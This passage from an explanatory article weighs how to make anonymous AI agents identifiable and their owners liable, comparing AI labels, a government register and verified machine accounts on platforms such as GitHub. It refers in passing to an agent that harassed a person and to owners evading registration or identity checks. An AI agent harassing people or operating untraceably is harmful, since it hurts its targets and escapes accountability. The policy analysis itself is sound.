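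The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not damage to reputation. For now, someone harmed by an agent whose owner is anonymous could have a good claim but be unable to identify anyone to sue.

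### Identifying agents without registering everyone

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable, make their ownership traceable and hold owners liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. He worries about scale as well as his own case, arguing that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without anyone being able to trace it.

Labelling an agent as AI is the mildest measure. It would take little effort, let the owner keep her name private, and help people who might otherwise mistake an agent for a person. But Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent, and a label would not have told him who was running it.

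Officials could use a government register to identify an agent's owner, but it would also include people whose agents only sort photographs at home. Officials, and anyone who broke into the database, could see who was running what, which would be especially dangerous for journalists or dissidents in a repressive country. The register would probably miss the owners who matter most, because someone planning to harass people would have little reason to register. Anyone could remove a registration check from the code, and if the agent used a local model, no provider could ask for proof of registration. Strict enforcement would mean monitoring what people run on their own computers.

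A narrower approach would require identification only when an agent acts in public. GitHub, for instance, could verify who owns each machine account and release the name only under a court order. Owners could still use pseudonyms, and people who run agents only for private use at home would not have to identify themselves.

An identity check has drawbacks too. GitHub would hold sensitive identity records that someone could steal, and an owner could avoid the check by running her agent through an ordinary account. To prevent that, GitHub would have to verify everyone, including human contributors with good reasons to stay anonymous. Anonymity can also help an investigation, since MJ Rathbun's owner might never have published the SOUL.md file if that had meant giving a name.

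Verified machine accounts seem worth trying, but a general register would intrude on many people and still miss the most determined abusers. Some companies are already moving towards giving agents their own identities. OpenClaw says that agents in Microsoft Scout, a business product built on its technology, have "their own identity". The foundation's council on agent identity could help develop a common standard for other agents, but developers of forks could leave it out.

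Websites could encourage owners to adopt such a standard by giving identified agents higher limits, for example on open pull requests. Projects such as matplotlib could still refuse agents altogether.
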